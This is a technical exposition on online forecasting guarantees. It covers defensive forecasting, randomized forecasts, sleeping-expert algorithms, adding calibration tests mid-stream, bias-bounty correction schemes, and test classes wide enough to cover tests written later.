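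Suppose first that the forecaster is deterministic and the outcomes react as in Dawid's construction. The tester then gains at least 1/2 in every round, so over 1,000 rounds the forecaster loses at least 500, even though it knows the rule in advance.

Vovk's condition excludes this rule, though it allows some jumps. For each outcome, the tester's gain must be a lower semicontinuous function of the forecast, which means that its value at a jump can't exceed the lower of the values it approaches from either side. If the outcome is 0, the step rule's gain is close to −1/2 for forecasts just below 1/2 but +1/2 at 1/2 itself, which violates the condition. A tester who lowered the stake steadily from +1 at 0.49 to −1 at 0.51 would meet the condition, and the forecaster could then forecast 0.50 and lose nothing.

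Now suppose the forecaster randomizes, predicting 0.49 or 0.51 with equal probability, and the adversary sees only these probabilities. As in the earlier example with these two forecasts, the errors nearly cancel, and the tester gains only 0.01 per round on average, or 10 over 1,000 rounds. That is less than the total's standard deviation of about 16.

In the third timing, the forecaster mixes the same two values, but the tester chooses the sign after seeing the outcome. The tester then gains $|y - p|$, which is 0.49 or 0.51, in every round, so the total is again about 500. When a test may depend on the outcome, a forecaster can prevent this only by being nearly certain and right.

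The mixture of 0.49 and 0.51 follows from a general recipe. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) handles a discontinuous rule by "smearing" it, which means replacing the stake at each forecast with an average of the stakes at nearby points, using weights that change continuously. The smeared rule has a safe forecast by the argument above. The forecaster then announces one of the points near that forecast at random, using the weights there as probabilities. For the step rule and the points 0.49 and 0.51, the smeared stake is zero at 0.50, where the two weights are equal. With 0/1 outcomes, randomizing between two neighbouring values is always enough.

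The forecaster can't be safe on every draw, so Vovk adds an account from which the forecaster bets on the draws at the announced probabilities. The tester's capital never exceeds this account by more than a small percentage fixed in advance. So the tester can get rich only if the forecaster also gets rich betting on the draws, which would be evidence that the random number generator was faulty.

Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, had already shown that a randomizing forecaster can pass any given battery of statistical tests. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, found a limit to this result. Suppose the gap between possible forecasts in each round is always at least $\Delta$, and the adversary sets the outcome to 0 if the forecaster is more likely than not to forecast above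 1/2, and to 1 otherwise. The step rule then gains at least $\Delta/2$ per round on average. For a gap of 0.02 this is 0.01, exactly what the mixture of 0.49 and 0.51 loses, so no other mixture with that gap does better against this adversary. To keep the total loss bounded, the forecaster must narrow the gap over time. If the gap in round $t$ is $1/t^2$, the expected losses to the step rule add up to less than 1, however long the game lasts.

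### A new test in every round

Takemura's lemma limits the tester's gains but not their losses, so on its own it can be a weak guarantee. If the tester stakes +1 in every round, the forecaster always says 1. The tester never gains, but if all 1,000 outcomes are 0, the forecasts have a total bias of +1,000. To limit the bias in both directions, the forecaster plays against an imaginary tester whose stakes depend on the errors so far.

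Vovk carries this out for features that change in every round. Let $\Phi_t(x, P, y)$ be a vector, possibly with infinitely many entries, that varies continuously with the forecast and the outcome. Let $\Psi_t$ be $\Phi_t$ minus its average under the forecast. Some forecasting strategy then guarantees, for every $T$,

$$\Big\| \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Psi_t(x_t, P_t, y_t) \Big\|^2 \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\| \Psi_t(x_t, P_t, y_t) \big\|^2 .$$

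For 0/1 outcomes one can picture $k$ slots, each of which holds one test per round. Before each forecast someone fills slot $j$ with a weight function $g_{t,j}$, which may be completely different from the one in the previous round. The running bias of the slot is

$$B_j = \sum_{t} g_{t,j}(x_t, p_t)\,(p_t - y_t) .$$

The imaginary tester's gain in a round is $2(p-y)\sum_j B_j\, g_{t,j}(x,p)$, where $B_j$ is the bias of slot $j$ before that round. This is the cross term from ordinary defensive forecasting. The tester's total gain equals the sum of the squared slot biases minus the sum of all squared one-round errors, and by Takemura's lemma this total gain never rises above zero. If the weights are between −1 and 1, the squared slot biases therefore add up to at most $kT$, the same bound as for a fixed set of $k$ tests. If there is only one slot, its bias is at most $\sqrt{T}$, about 32 after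 1,000 rounds, even if it never holds the same test twice.

The argument requires each $g_{t,j}$ to be specified only in round $t$, before the forecast. Whoever fills the slots can therefore use the entire record up to that point to choose the tests that look most damaging.

In *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization*, Lee, Noarov and colleagues (2021) prove a stronger bound for many slots. In each round of their game, the adversary reveals a new list of $d$ loss functions, the learner moves, and the adversary responds. They compare the learner's largest total loss with what the learner could have guaranteed if the adversary had moved first in each round. With losses between −1 and 1, the excess is at most $4\sqrt{T \ln d}$. In forecasting, an adversary who moved first would reveal the outcome's probability, which the forecaster could round to a grid and repeat, so the loss used for comparison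 is only the rounding error. Each slot needs two losses, one for each direction of bias. For 1,000 slots and 100,000 rounds, the bound on every slot's bias is about 3,500 plus rounding error, on average over the forecaster's random draws, compared with 10,000 from the bound $\sqrt{kT}$. Because the forecaster randomizes, these tests need not be continuous.

All these bounds apply to a slot's total, not to each test the slot has held. Consider an example with a single slot and 1,000 rounds, in which the outcomes alternate between 0 and 1, starting with 0. The slot holds the test "every round" for the first 500 rounds and "even rounds" from round 501. During the first half, the forecaster again repeats the previous outcome and is wrong in every round but the first. On the even rounds, the forecast is 0 and the outcome is 1, which contributes −250 to the slot's bias. On the odd rounds after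 the first, the forecast is 1 and the outcome is 0, which contributes +249. The slot's bias after 500 rounds is therefore −1.

In the second half the forecaster predicts 1 on every even round to correct the remaining −1, and is right each time. The odd rounds no longer count toward the slot's bias, so the forecaster may predict anything there. If it predicts 1 there too, the slot's final bias is still −1, well within the limit of 32. But over the whole record the bias is −250 on "even rounds", which the slot did not hold in the first half, and +249 on "every round", which it did not hold in the second. If each test had had its own slot throughout, the forecaster could have kept the size of both biases below $\sqrt{2 \times 1{,}000}$, or about 45.

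## Adding tests while forecasting continues

In the example with a single slot, the forecaster ended with a bias of about 250 on each of two tests because neither had its own slot for the whole record. A test invented during forecasting can still have its own slot from the round in which it arrives. Research on "sleeping experts" provides methods for adding slots late.

### Experts that sleep

In prediction with expert advice, a learner combines the recommendations of several experts, which may be people, models or simple rules. In each round, the learner and every expert incur a loss, which measures how bad each one's choice was. The learner's regret against an expert is the learner's total loss minus the expert's.

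A sleeping expert gives no advice on some rounds, and only the rounds on which it is awake count toward the regret. Suppose a snow model makes forecasts on 270 winter days over three years. The regret against it is the learner's loss on those 270 days minus the model's loss on the same days. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, trace the idea to work by Avrim Blum in 1997. They give algorithms whose regret against every expert $i$ is at most

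$$C\sqrt{n_i\,\big(\ln N + \ln\ln T\big)} ,$$

where $n_i$ is the number of rounds on which the expert is awake, $N$ is the number of experts, $C$ is a constant and losses lie between 0 and 1. A test invented after round $s$ corresponds to an expert that slept through the first $s$ rounds. It has $T - s$ rounds left, and the permitted regret depends on those rounds alone, apart from the logarithms.

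The learner can handle the missing advice by treating its own forecast as the sleeping expert's. The expert's loss then equals the learner's, so the round adds nothing to the regret against that expert. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) uses this method to combine temperature forecasts.

*Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (Chernov and Vovk, 2009) achieves the same kind of guarantee with defensive forecasting. Each of the $N$ experts starts with a capital of 1. In each round, an expert's capital is multiplied by $e^{\eta(\text{learner's loss} - \text{expert's loss})}$ if it is awake and stays the same if it is asleep, where $\eta$ is a constant that depends on the loss function. The forecaster uses the familiar search to find a forecast at which neither outcome can raise the average capital. The average therefore never exceeds 1, so no expert's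 capital exceeds $N$, and the regret against each expert is at most $\ln(N)/\eta$.

For logarithmic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, $\eta$ is 1. With 1,000 experts, the regret is then at most 6.9, however long the game lasts. Bounds this small are possible only for certain loss functions, while the square-root bound holds for any losses between 0 and 1.

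### A growing list

If new experts keep arriving, their total number $N$ is unknown at the start. *Achieving All with No Parameters* (Luo and Schapire, 2015) gives an algorithm, AdaNormalHedge, that doesn't require $N$ as an input. For each expert, it stores the regret so far, $R$, and the sum $C$ of the absolute differences between the expert's loss and the learner's. An expert's weight grows roughly like $e^{R^2/3C}$ when its regret is positive, and is zero when its regret is −1 or lower. The logarithm in the regret bound depends only on the number of experts that have appeared so far. With 1,000 experts, the regret against one that is awake for 4,000 of 10,000 rounds is at most about 376, or less than 0.1 per round.

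*Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (Mourtada and Maillard, 2017) studies experts that arrive over time, for loss functions that include logarithmic loss and squared error. In its algorithm GrowingHedge, an expert that arrives when the learner's total loss is $L$ enters with weight $\pi e^{-\eta L}$, as if its own loss so far were also $L$. The number $\pi$ can be chosen when the expert arrives. If $\pi$ is 1 for every expert, the learner's regret against any expert since that expert arrived is at most the logarithm of the number of experts so far, divided by $\eta$.

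Another choice protects an expert from being crowded out by later arrivals. If $m$ experts enter together in round $\tau$ and each gets $\pi = 1/(\tau m)$, the regret against each of them since entry is at most

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\Big(\ln m + \ln \tau + \ln(1 + \ln T)\Big) .$$

This is about 11.0 for logarithmic loss and a single expert who joins in round 6,000 of 10,000, even if a million more experts join later. Computing time per round grows only in proportion to the number of experts present.

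An old expert may also become useful after a poor start, so Mourtada and Maillard compare the learner with sequences that switch between experts. If at most one expert arrives per round, each switch to a new expert adds about $\ln T$ to the regret bound under logarithmic loss, where $T$ is the number of rounds, and each switch back to an older expert adds about $2\ln T$. For 10,000 rounds, these are about 9 and 18.

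### Why low regret does not give multicalibration

*Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (Blum and Lykouris, 2019) applies the method to decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. Each group can propose its own decision rules, and each rule is awake only for members of that group. The learner's regret on a group $g$ is at most of order $\sqrt{T(g)\ln N}$, where $T(g)$ is the number of group members who have appeared and $N$ is the number of rules.

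Blum and Lykouris also remark that rules can join at any time. If someone notices halfway through that a group is getting poor decisions, they can propose a better rule, and from then on the learner will do nearly as well as that rule on the group's members. The regret guarantees for other groups still hold. However, Blum and Lykouris warn that their result doesn't seem to have direct implications for multicalibration.

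Regret compares the learner with the experts on the list, while bias compares forecasts with outcomes. Suppose the event happens to 900 of a group's 1,000 members and the only expert always says 0.7. A learner that repeats 0.7 has zero regret, but its forecasts for the group sum to 700, so its bias is 700 − 900 = −200.

Blum and Lykouris point to another obstacle, which is that multicalibration tends to require a "no negative regret" property. Regret is negative when the learner does better than an expert, and ordinary bounds put no limit on how far it may fall below zero. Their example shows how this can cause trouble. Members of a small group arrive on odd rounds and everyone else on even rounds, and there are three rules:

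| Rule | Loss on odd rounds | Loss on even rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Global rule | 1 | 0 |
| Small group's rule | 0.2 | Asleep |
| Whole population's rule | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Without the whole population's rule, the learner soon uses the small group's rule on odd rounds and the global rule on even rounds, and its loss over 1,000 rounds is about 100. Adding the whole population's rule raises the loss to about 150 or more. AdaNormalHedge gives each rule a single weight, and the global rule's weight falls to zero because of its failures on odd rounds. The learner then follows the whole population's rule on at least half of the even rounds. All the regret guarantees still hold, since the whole population's rule would have lost 200.

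Under a regret bound, good results on one part of a group can offset bad results on another. Multicalibration prevents this by requiring the bias to be small in both directions at each forecast value separately.

The same algorithms can control bias if the experts are used to track errors instead of giving advice. For each test $g$, the forecaster creates two experts, one whose gain in a round is $g(x_t,p_t)(y_t-p_t)$ and one whose gain is the negative of this. It then chooses each forecast so that the weighted average gain of the awake experts is at most zero, whatever the outcome. If the regret is at most $R$, each expert's total gain is at most $R$ more than the total of these weighted averages. Since that total is at most zero, neither expert for $g$ gains more than $R$, and the bias on $g$ lies between $-R$ and $R$.

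### Start times and splitting intervals

Huang and colleagues build their 2026 algorithm on this principle. Each of their experts has four labels:

- a start time $s$, before which it sleeps
- a test, which selects rounds by their context
- an interval of forecast values
- a sign, which says whether the expert counts outcomes above or below the forecast

An expert is awake if its start time has passed and its interval is in use. At first the only interval is the whole range from 0 to 1, and the forecaster predicts 0.5, the midpoint. Once the forecaster has used an interval enough times, the interval splits in half, and the midpoint of each half becomes a possible forecast.

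The splitting rule balances rounding error against learning error. After $n$ uses, an interval of width $w$ can contribute a rounding error of about $nw$, while the error from learning is about $\sqrt{nL}$, where $L = \ln(eT \times \text{number of tests})$. The interval splits when the two are equal, at $n = L/w^2$. With 10,000 rounds and 100 tests, $L$ is about 14.8, so the whole range splits after about 15 uses, an interval of width 1/2 after about 59, and one of width 1/4 after about 237. The forecaster therefore gets a fine grid only around the values it uses often.

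To choose a forecast, the algorithm adds up the weights of the awake experts whose tests select the current context. For each interval $I$, let $b_I$ be their total weight and $a_I$ the weight on the "above" side minus the weight on the "below" side. With midpoint $r_I$ and width $w_I$, the forecaster looks for probabilities $\pi_I$ such that

$$\sum_I \pi_I\big(a_I\,(y - r_I) - b_I w_I\big) \le 0$$

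for every outcome $y$ between 0 and 1. The left side is a straight line in $y$, so it is enough to check $y = 0$ and $y = 1$. This makes the search a linear program with two constraints on the outcome, regardless of the number of tests.

Here is an example with two intervals, where the last two columns give the expression in the large brackets:

| Interval | Midpoint | $a_I$ | $b_I$ | If $y=0$ | If $y=1$ |
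|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.375 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.375 |

Always predicting 0.25 gives a positive value when the outcome is 1, and always predicting 0.75 gives one when the outcome is 0. Choosing each with probability one half gives an average of −0.125 for either outcome. Probabilities that keep the average at or below zero, whatever the outcome, always exist. If the forecaster knew the outcome, it could choose the interval containing it and get a value of at most zero, and a minimax theorem extends this to an unknown outcome.

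The start times let the algorithm control bias on every unbroken stretch of rounds. For a stretch that begins in round $s$, the experts with start time $s$ count only rounds from $s$ onward. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023) describes the same construction, with initial weights proportional to $1/s^2$. These weights fall slowly enough that a late start adds only about $2\ln s$ inside the square root.

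The algorithm also adapts to easier sequences without taking the type of sequence as input. The table shows its rates for a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Situation | Multicalibration error | For $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial outcomes, with tests | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| One constant probability, calibration only | $\sqrt{T}$ | 1,000 |
| $J = 4$ stretches, each with a constant probability, calibration only | $\sqrt{JT}$ | 2,000 |
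| A risk score with $K = 4$ levels, with tests for its cutoffs | $\sqrt{BKT}$, with $B = 3$ | 3,464 |

With 100 stretches, $\sqrt{JT}$ is 10,000, which is no better than the worst case. In the last row, the probability may change every round because the next patient may have a different risk level. The sequence is still easy if the tests include "elevated risk or worse", "high risk or worse" and "critical". $B$ measures the weight needed to build the cutoffs from the tests.

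### What a late test would need

Much of this algorithm would work for a test added late. The sleeping-experts routine can take new experts, the linear program stays the same size, and the start times already let a running total start from zero in any round.

But Huang and colleagues prove their theorem for a finite family of tests fixed in advance. The algorithm takes the number of rounds and the family as inputs. The experts' initial weights depend on the number of tests, and so does $L$, which determines when intervals split. The proof also bounds the probability of an unlucky run by summing over all the tests in the family.

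A natural extension would reserve places at the start for tests added later. If the forecaster planned for 1,000 tests when only 100 were known, $L$ would rise only from 14.8 to 17.1. Each new test would have to be added before the forecaster's next random draw. Huang and colleagues do not prove that this extension works.

In *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration*, the list of possible forecasts grows during forecasting, but the family of tests does not. The algorithm averages past outcomes to find new candidate forecasts and starts comparing two candidates once both are available. It may find a useful candidate only after the rounds on which it would have helped, so it averages over nested stretches of rounds. Short stretches supply candidates early, and long ones support fine distinctions.

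### A test that arrives at round 6,000

Suppose a forecaster has predicted surgical complications for 6,000 of 10,000 patients when someone proposes a new test. On the existing record, the test has a bias of +600, meaning the forecasts it selects were too high by 600 in total. For simplicity, assume the test selects all 4,000 remaining patients and is the only test with an account.

If the account starts at zero after round 6,000, defensive forecasting keeps the squared bias from growing by more than 1 per round. After 4,000 more rounds, the bias since round 6,000 is at most $\sqrt{4{,}000}$, or about 63, and the bias over the whole record is between 537 and 663.

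If the account starts at 600, the same argument gives

$$\sqrt{600^2 + 4{,}000} \approx 603$$

as the limit on the final bias over the whole record. The debt can therefore hardly grow, but nothing guarantees that it will shrink. If none of the remaining patients has a complication, no forecast can be too low, and the debt stays at 600 or more.

When the outcomes do allow the accumulated error to be cancelled, the later forecasts have to be wrong in the opposite direction. Cancelling an error of 600 over 4,000 rounds requires an average error of 0.15 per round. The one-test version of defensive forecasting does this abruptly, by forecasting 0 as long as the accumulated error is positive. If every second patient has a complication, it forecasts 0 for 1,200 patients in a row, 600 of whom have one.

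The debt also weakens the control of other tests. Suppose nine tests have had accounts since round 1. Their squared biases add up to at most 9 × 6,000 = 54,000 at round 6,000. Once the new test is added, the sum can grow by at most 10 per round. If the new account starts at zero, the sum is at most 94,000 at round 10,000, so no account exceeds about 307. If it starts at 600, the limit on every account rises to about 674, because the bound applies to the sum of all ten squares.

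With 1,000 tests, the limit from squares is about 3,160 even if the new account starts at zero. This limit is little use for a test with 4,000 rounds left. If the tests vary smoothly with the forecast, the forecaster can instead use AdaNormalHedge with two signed experts per test. Luo and Schapire's bound then limits the new test's later bias to about 776.

### Should the past debt count?

An overseer who wants reliable forecasts from now on should start the running total of bias for a newly added test at zero. The first 6,000 patients received risk estimates that were too high, and giving the next 4,000 estimates that are too low does not help the first group. Offsetting earlier errors can also make the record look better than the forecasts were, since a total bias of zero may consist of +600 in one period and −600 in the next.

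There is a stronger case for counting the error from before a test was added when the total error matters to the same people throughout. If an insurer charges its customers according to the forecasts and the early forecasts were too high, later forecasts that are too low would return the overcharge. But a refund would do the same without distorting the forecasts, which other people may be using to make decisions.

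The old record is still useful as evidence. If the test selected all 6,000 earlier rounds, the forecasts were too high by 0.1 on average, and an overseer may conclude that the model behind them needs correcting. If the error persists, lowering the forecasts by 0.1 removes it. Also offsetting the error accumulated in the earlier rounds would require lowering them by 0.25.

An overseer can start the account at zero for choosing forecasts and still keep the 600 in the record used to judge the forecaster. The overseer should not let the forecaster decide when accounts restart, because frequent restarts permit more total bias. With a fresh account every 100 rounds, the permitted bias would be 10 in each block, or up to 400 over the remaining 4,000 rounds, instead of 63.

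## Correcting a trained predictor as people find new failures

An overseer who finds that a model's forecasts for some patients were too high by 0.1 on average may want to correct the model. The correction may be useless if an adversary chooses the outcomes, since later outcomes need not resemble earlier ones. It is more useful if all cases come from one fixed probability distribution, as when patients arrive at random from a stable population. A correction that works on a large enough sample then works about equally well on new cases.

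*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) uses this fact to let outsiders keep correcting a model after its release. In a bias bounty, an organisation rewards people for finding groups on which its model does badly, much as software companies pay for reports of security flaws.

### What people submit

A submission consists of a group $g$ and a replacement model $h$ for that group. The group is a rule for deciding from the recorded features whether a case belongs. Both $g$ and $h$ can be arbitrarily complex, and nobody has to list the groups beforehand.

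Let $L(f)$ be the average loss of the current model $f$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $L(f \mid g)$ be its loss among members of the group. The pair is a "certificate of sub-optimality" if the group's share $\mu$ of all cases and the gain

$$\Delta = L(f \mid g) - L(h \mid g)$$

are both positive.

The rule guards against cherry-picking failures because the organiser can apply it to cases the submitter has never seen. The replacement model shows that improvement is possible, which is not always the case. A face recognition system, for instance, may do badly on blurry images because nobody can do better.

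The group is a test with weights 0 and 1, although this scheme measures loss instead of bias. Someone who finds a bias can supply a replacement at once. If the forecasts for a group are too high by $b$ on average, subtracting $b$ from each of them gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f - b - y)^2 \mid g\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f-y)^2 \mid g\big] - b^2 ,$$

so removing a bias of 0.1 lowers the group's squared error by 0.01. A replacement can also improve on forecasts that have no bias on the group, such as the constant forecast of 0.5 for alternating outcomes.

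The organiser estimates $\mu$ and $\Delta$ on held-out data, labelled cases that the submitters have not seen. If the product $\mu\Delta$ is large enough, the new model uses $h$ for members of the group and the old model for everyone else. Later corrections go in front of earlier ones, so the model becomes a list of questions, such as "Does this patient smoke? If so, use model 2. If not, is this patient over 60? If so, use model 1."

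### Why the corrections run out

A correction changes nothing outside its group, so it lowers the total loss by exactly $\mu\Delta$. For a group with 20 percent of the cases ($\mu = 0.2$) and a gain of $\Delta = 0.05$, the reduction is 0.01. Loss cannot fall below zero, so at most 100 such corrections are possible if it starts at 1 or less, and at most 26 if it starts at 0.26. In general, if every correction lowers the loss by at least $\varepsilon$, the number of corrections is at most the starting loss divided by $\varepsilon$.

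The organiser knows $\mu\Delta$ only approximately, so Globus-Harris and colleagues accept a pair if its measured product is at least $\tfrac34\varepsilon$. With enough held-out data, this check accepts every pair with a true product of at least $\varepsilon$ and rejects every pair with a true product below $\varepsilon/2$, so there can be at most $2/\varepsilon$ corrections. Submitters can learn about the held-out data from earlier decisions, but the amount of data needed to allow for this grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. The amount needed grows much faster as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^3$. For a million submissions, the theorem requires roughly a million held-out cases if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and a billion if it is 0.01.

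The limit on corrections also limits the cost. An organiser who pays $1,000 for each reduction of 0.01 in the loss will never pay more than $100,000 in total.

In a 2022 trial with 83 students, one team's first two corrections, separate models for men and for women, cut the error rate from 27.96 to 16.98 percent. The team's next 13 corrections together lowered it only to 16.68 percent. The last of them cut the error rate in its group from 56 to 32 percent, but the group contained only 0.09 percent of the cases, so the overall error rate fell by about 0.02 percentage points.

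### When one correction undoes another

Groups can overlap, so correcting a model's predictions for one group may worsen them for a group corrected earlier. Suppose a model makes yes-or-no predictions for 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are over 60, 300 smoke, and 100 are in both groups. The table shows the number of wrong predictions.

| Model | Over 60, non-smokers (100) | Over 60, smokers (100) | Younger smokers (200) | All others (600) | Total |
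|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 30 | 80 | 120 | 260 |
| After a correction for the over-60s | 20 | 10 | 80 | 120 | 230 |
| After a correction for smokers | 20 | 25 | 20 | 120 | 185 |
| After a repair for the over-60s | 20 | 10 | 20 | 120 | 170 |

The correction for smokers cuts their errors from 90 to 45 and lowers the total, but it raises the error rate among the over-60s from 15 to 22.5 percent.

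To prevent this, after each correction the organiser compares the current model with every earlier version on every earlier group. If an old version does sufficiently better on a group, the organiser adds a repair, an entry at the front of the list that sends members of the group back to that version. Here the over-60s return to the model in the second row. A repair may harm another group, so the organiser repeats the check. The process must end because each repair also lowers the total loss and counts towards the same limit of $2/\varepsilon$.

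Resubmitting a group's original replacement model would not always be enough, since other corrections may have helped the group in the meantime. Globus-Harris and colleagues saw this when they predicted employment in New York from census data. For three racial groups, the best earlier version of the predictor was the one that followed a correction for old people, and it was more accurate on each group than the model trained only on that group's members.

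With high probability, the repairs keep the loss on every group $g_j$ in the list within a margin of its best earlier value:

$$L(f_t \mid g_j) \le \min_{\ell < t} L(f_\ell \mid g_j) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_j} .$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the margin is 0.05 for a group with 20 percent of the cases. It is 1 for a group with 1 percent, which gives that group no protection.

### Failures that nobody has found

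Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, independently found the same way of placing corrections in front of a model, and called it Prepend. They fix a class of groups and a class of replacement models in advance, and the algorithm stops when no pair of a group and a replacement improves the model by enough. The guarantee then covers every group in the class, including those no person thought of.

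A bounty doesn't require anyone to list the groups in advance, so people can submit groups they think of only after using the model. But the guarantee is weaker, because when submissions stop passing the check, either the model is close to the best possible one or people have failed to find its remaining faults. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth point out that, in general, no feasible amount of data and computation can rule out the second explanation.

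Nothing stops a repair from also raising the error for an undiscovered group. When the same researchers predicted incomes in Oregon, corrections for young and middle-aged people significantly raised the error for a group of about 550 people that included Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. Nobody had submitted that group at that point, so no repair followed.

### The income-prediction contest

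*Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the scheme in a university course in spring 2023. For just over a month, 139 students in 45 teams tried to improve a shared model that predicted annual income in the southern United States. The data covered 485,906 people with incomes of up to $100,000, described by 21 features such as age, occupation and education. The students received 70 percent of the records. The organisers used 15 percent to check submissions and kept the remaining 15 percent for a final test.

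The teams submitted 6,914 pairs, of which 3,137 came from a single team whose automated search filled the queue and delayed everyone else. Only 20 corrections, from 11 teams, were accepted into the shared model, and one team made the first seven. The model was fairly accurate at the start, and its overall error fell only slightly, though the error in some groups changed considerably.

Each pair also went to a separate model built only from that team's own submissions. The shared model ended with a lower test error than any of these, but the difference was tiny:

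| Model | Error on the checking data | Error on the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 16,900.12 | 17,010.49 |
| Best team's model | 16,948.26 | 17,012.32 |

The students were told to use root mean squared error. If the table reports that measure, a typical error was about $17,000, and the shared model's lead was $48 on the checking data and $1.83 on the test data. The drop suggests that most of the apparent advantage came from fitting the checking data.

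The contest doesn't show that the scheme beats ordinary ensembling, which usually means averaging several models' predictions, because the organisers did not report such an average. One team replaced its whole model with every successful correction and still finished fifth. There is reason to think averaging would have done well, because the squared error of an average of two models is the mean of their squared errors minus a quarter of the mean squared difference between their predictions. If the errors are in dollars, averaging the shared model with the best team's model would have beaten both, provided their predictions typically differed by more than about $350. Globus-Harris and colleagues report that the leading models made substantially different predictions for many people.

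The repairs largely worked. Several late corrections applied to the whole population, and each triggered repairs for groups on which an earlier version was better. On the test data, error rose after a group's introduction in only two cases, and one of the increases was slight. The two groups made up less than 1 percent and less than 0.1 percent of the records.

People were better than programs at finding groups that a model predicted poorly. Counting corrections to the teams' own models, 25.8 percent of manual submissions passed, compared with 13.6 percent of automated ones. Many teams chose groups that face pay discrimination, but a model may predict those groups' low incomes accurately. All 95 submissions that used the hearing-loss feature selected people without hearing loss, perhaps because students misread how the data was coded. No team submitted a correction just for people with hearing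 loss, who made up about 2.3 percent of the population.

### Later research and practice

Later research has mostly reduced the amount of data the method needs. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026) calls Prepend's requirement of about $1/\varepsilon^3$ cases suboptimal. Tosh and Hsu already had an algorithm based on sleeping experts that needs fewer cases, but it must store many intermediate models and choose among them at random for each prediction.

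*Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) keeps the simple list and adds random noise to each check, which limits how much any single record can influence the choice of corrections. The error then shrinks like $n^{-2/5}$ for $n$ cases, instead of $n^{-1/3}$ for Prepend, so reducing it tenfold takes about 316 times as much data rather than 1,000 times. However, the algorithm has to go through a finite list of groups and models, which an open bounty does not have. The evidence beyond the proof comes from simulations, and in one with 120 training cases a version without noise did better.

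In *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025) searched records up to November 2024 and found only five bias bounty programmes, all time-limited contests. Twitter was the only company to run one on its own AI tool, an image-cropping program, in 2021, and four judges scored the written reports. In the other programmes, participants looked for biased answers from language models or built separate models from supplied data. As the survey describes them, none of the five inserted accepted corrections into a running model.

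The survey also relays a criticism that Twitter's scoring discouraged work on small groups by giving more points for harms that affect more people. Paying in proportion to $\mu\Delta$ has the same effect. A gain of 0.2 for 1 percent of the population earns as much as a gain of 0.002 for everyone.

### What the data must contain

The checks measure improvement only on the population that supplied the held-out data. In the smoking example, the unrepaired correction adds 15 errors per 100 smokers over 60 and removes 30 per 100 younger smokers. At a clinic where older smokers outnumber younger ones by more than two to one, the same correction increases the total number of errors.

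The held-out data must also include members of the group, with known outcomes. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, a pair needs a measured product of 0.0075, so a group with 0.5 percent of the records cannot pass, even if the replacement model reduces its loss from 1 to 0. Some outcomes also take years to appear. Five-year survival, for example, is known only for patients treated at least five years ago, and treatment may have changed since.

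A replacement model can use only recorded features, so if the data lack the ones that matter for a group, no submission can show an improvement. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest that if the error on a group stays high despite many people's attempts to reduce it, the organisation should collect better data on that group. A new measurement can support a correction only if the organiser can also obtain it for held-out cases whose outcomes are known.

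## Test classes large enough to include tests not yet written

In a bias bounty, the organiser corrects a failure after people find it. A forecaster can also prepare for unknown tests by adopting a test class wide enough to include tests people think of later. The guarantee then covers those tests, even if an auditor picks one after seeing all the forecasts and outcomes.

Suppose the class contains every formula of at most 200 characters, written with 100 symbols and using the information in the context. There are $100^{200} = 10^{400}$ such formulas, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 921. With ten buckets and a million rounds, the earlier bound of $2\sqrt{2T\ln(2kn)}$ allows a bias of 0.086 per round on each formula, compared with 0.012 for a class of a million tests. After 100 million rounds it allows 0.0086. But the standard algorithm would have to keep running totals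 for all $10^{400}$ formulas, which no computer can do. The formulas also can't use facts missing from the context.

### Counting patterns instead of tests

Many useful classes are infinite. "Rounds with a pressure reading above $c$" is a different test for every number $c$, so a bound based on the number of tests is no help. Over $T$ rounds, however, many of these tests select the same rounds. Foster and colleagues therefore count patterns of selected rounds. If $N$ patterns are enough to reproduce every test in the class, and $T$ is large enough, some forecasting strategy satisfies

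$$\Pr\big[\text{worst average bias} > \theta\big] \le 8N\, e^{-T\theta^2/(64c)} ,$$

where $c$ depends only on the number of possible outcomes. For a finite class, $N$ is at most the number of tests. The bound becomes small when $\ln N$ is small compared with $T\theta^2$.

The patterns have to account for how a game unfolds, so each entry in a "sequential cover" specifies, for every possible course of the game so far, whether to select the next round. For each test and each complete course of the game, some entry must agree with the test in every round, but different courses can use different entries. For example, there could be one test for each of the $2^{999}$ possible sequences of the first 999 outcomes, which selects round 1,000 exactly when that sequence has occurred and never selects any other round. In any game, each test selects either round 1,000 or nothing, so two entries are enough,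 one that selects nothing and one that selects only round 1,000.

The same counting shows how much the permitted bias grows when tests can be revised. Suppose an overseer has 1,000 basic rules and may switch from one to another up to five times in 10,000 rounds. Including every possible choice of switching times and rules raises the logarithm of the number of tests from 6.9 to about 83, so the permitted bias grows by a factor of about 3.5. A test that includes no rounds before round 6,000 and then follows a basic rule needs only one switch, if "never" is among the basic rules. Foster and colleagues prove that the average bias still tends to zero for suitable classes if the number of switches grows more slowly than $T$.

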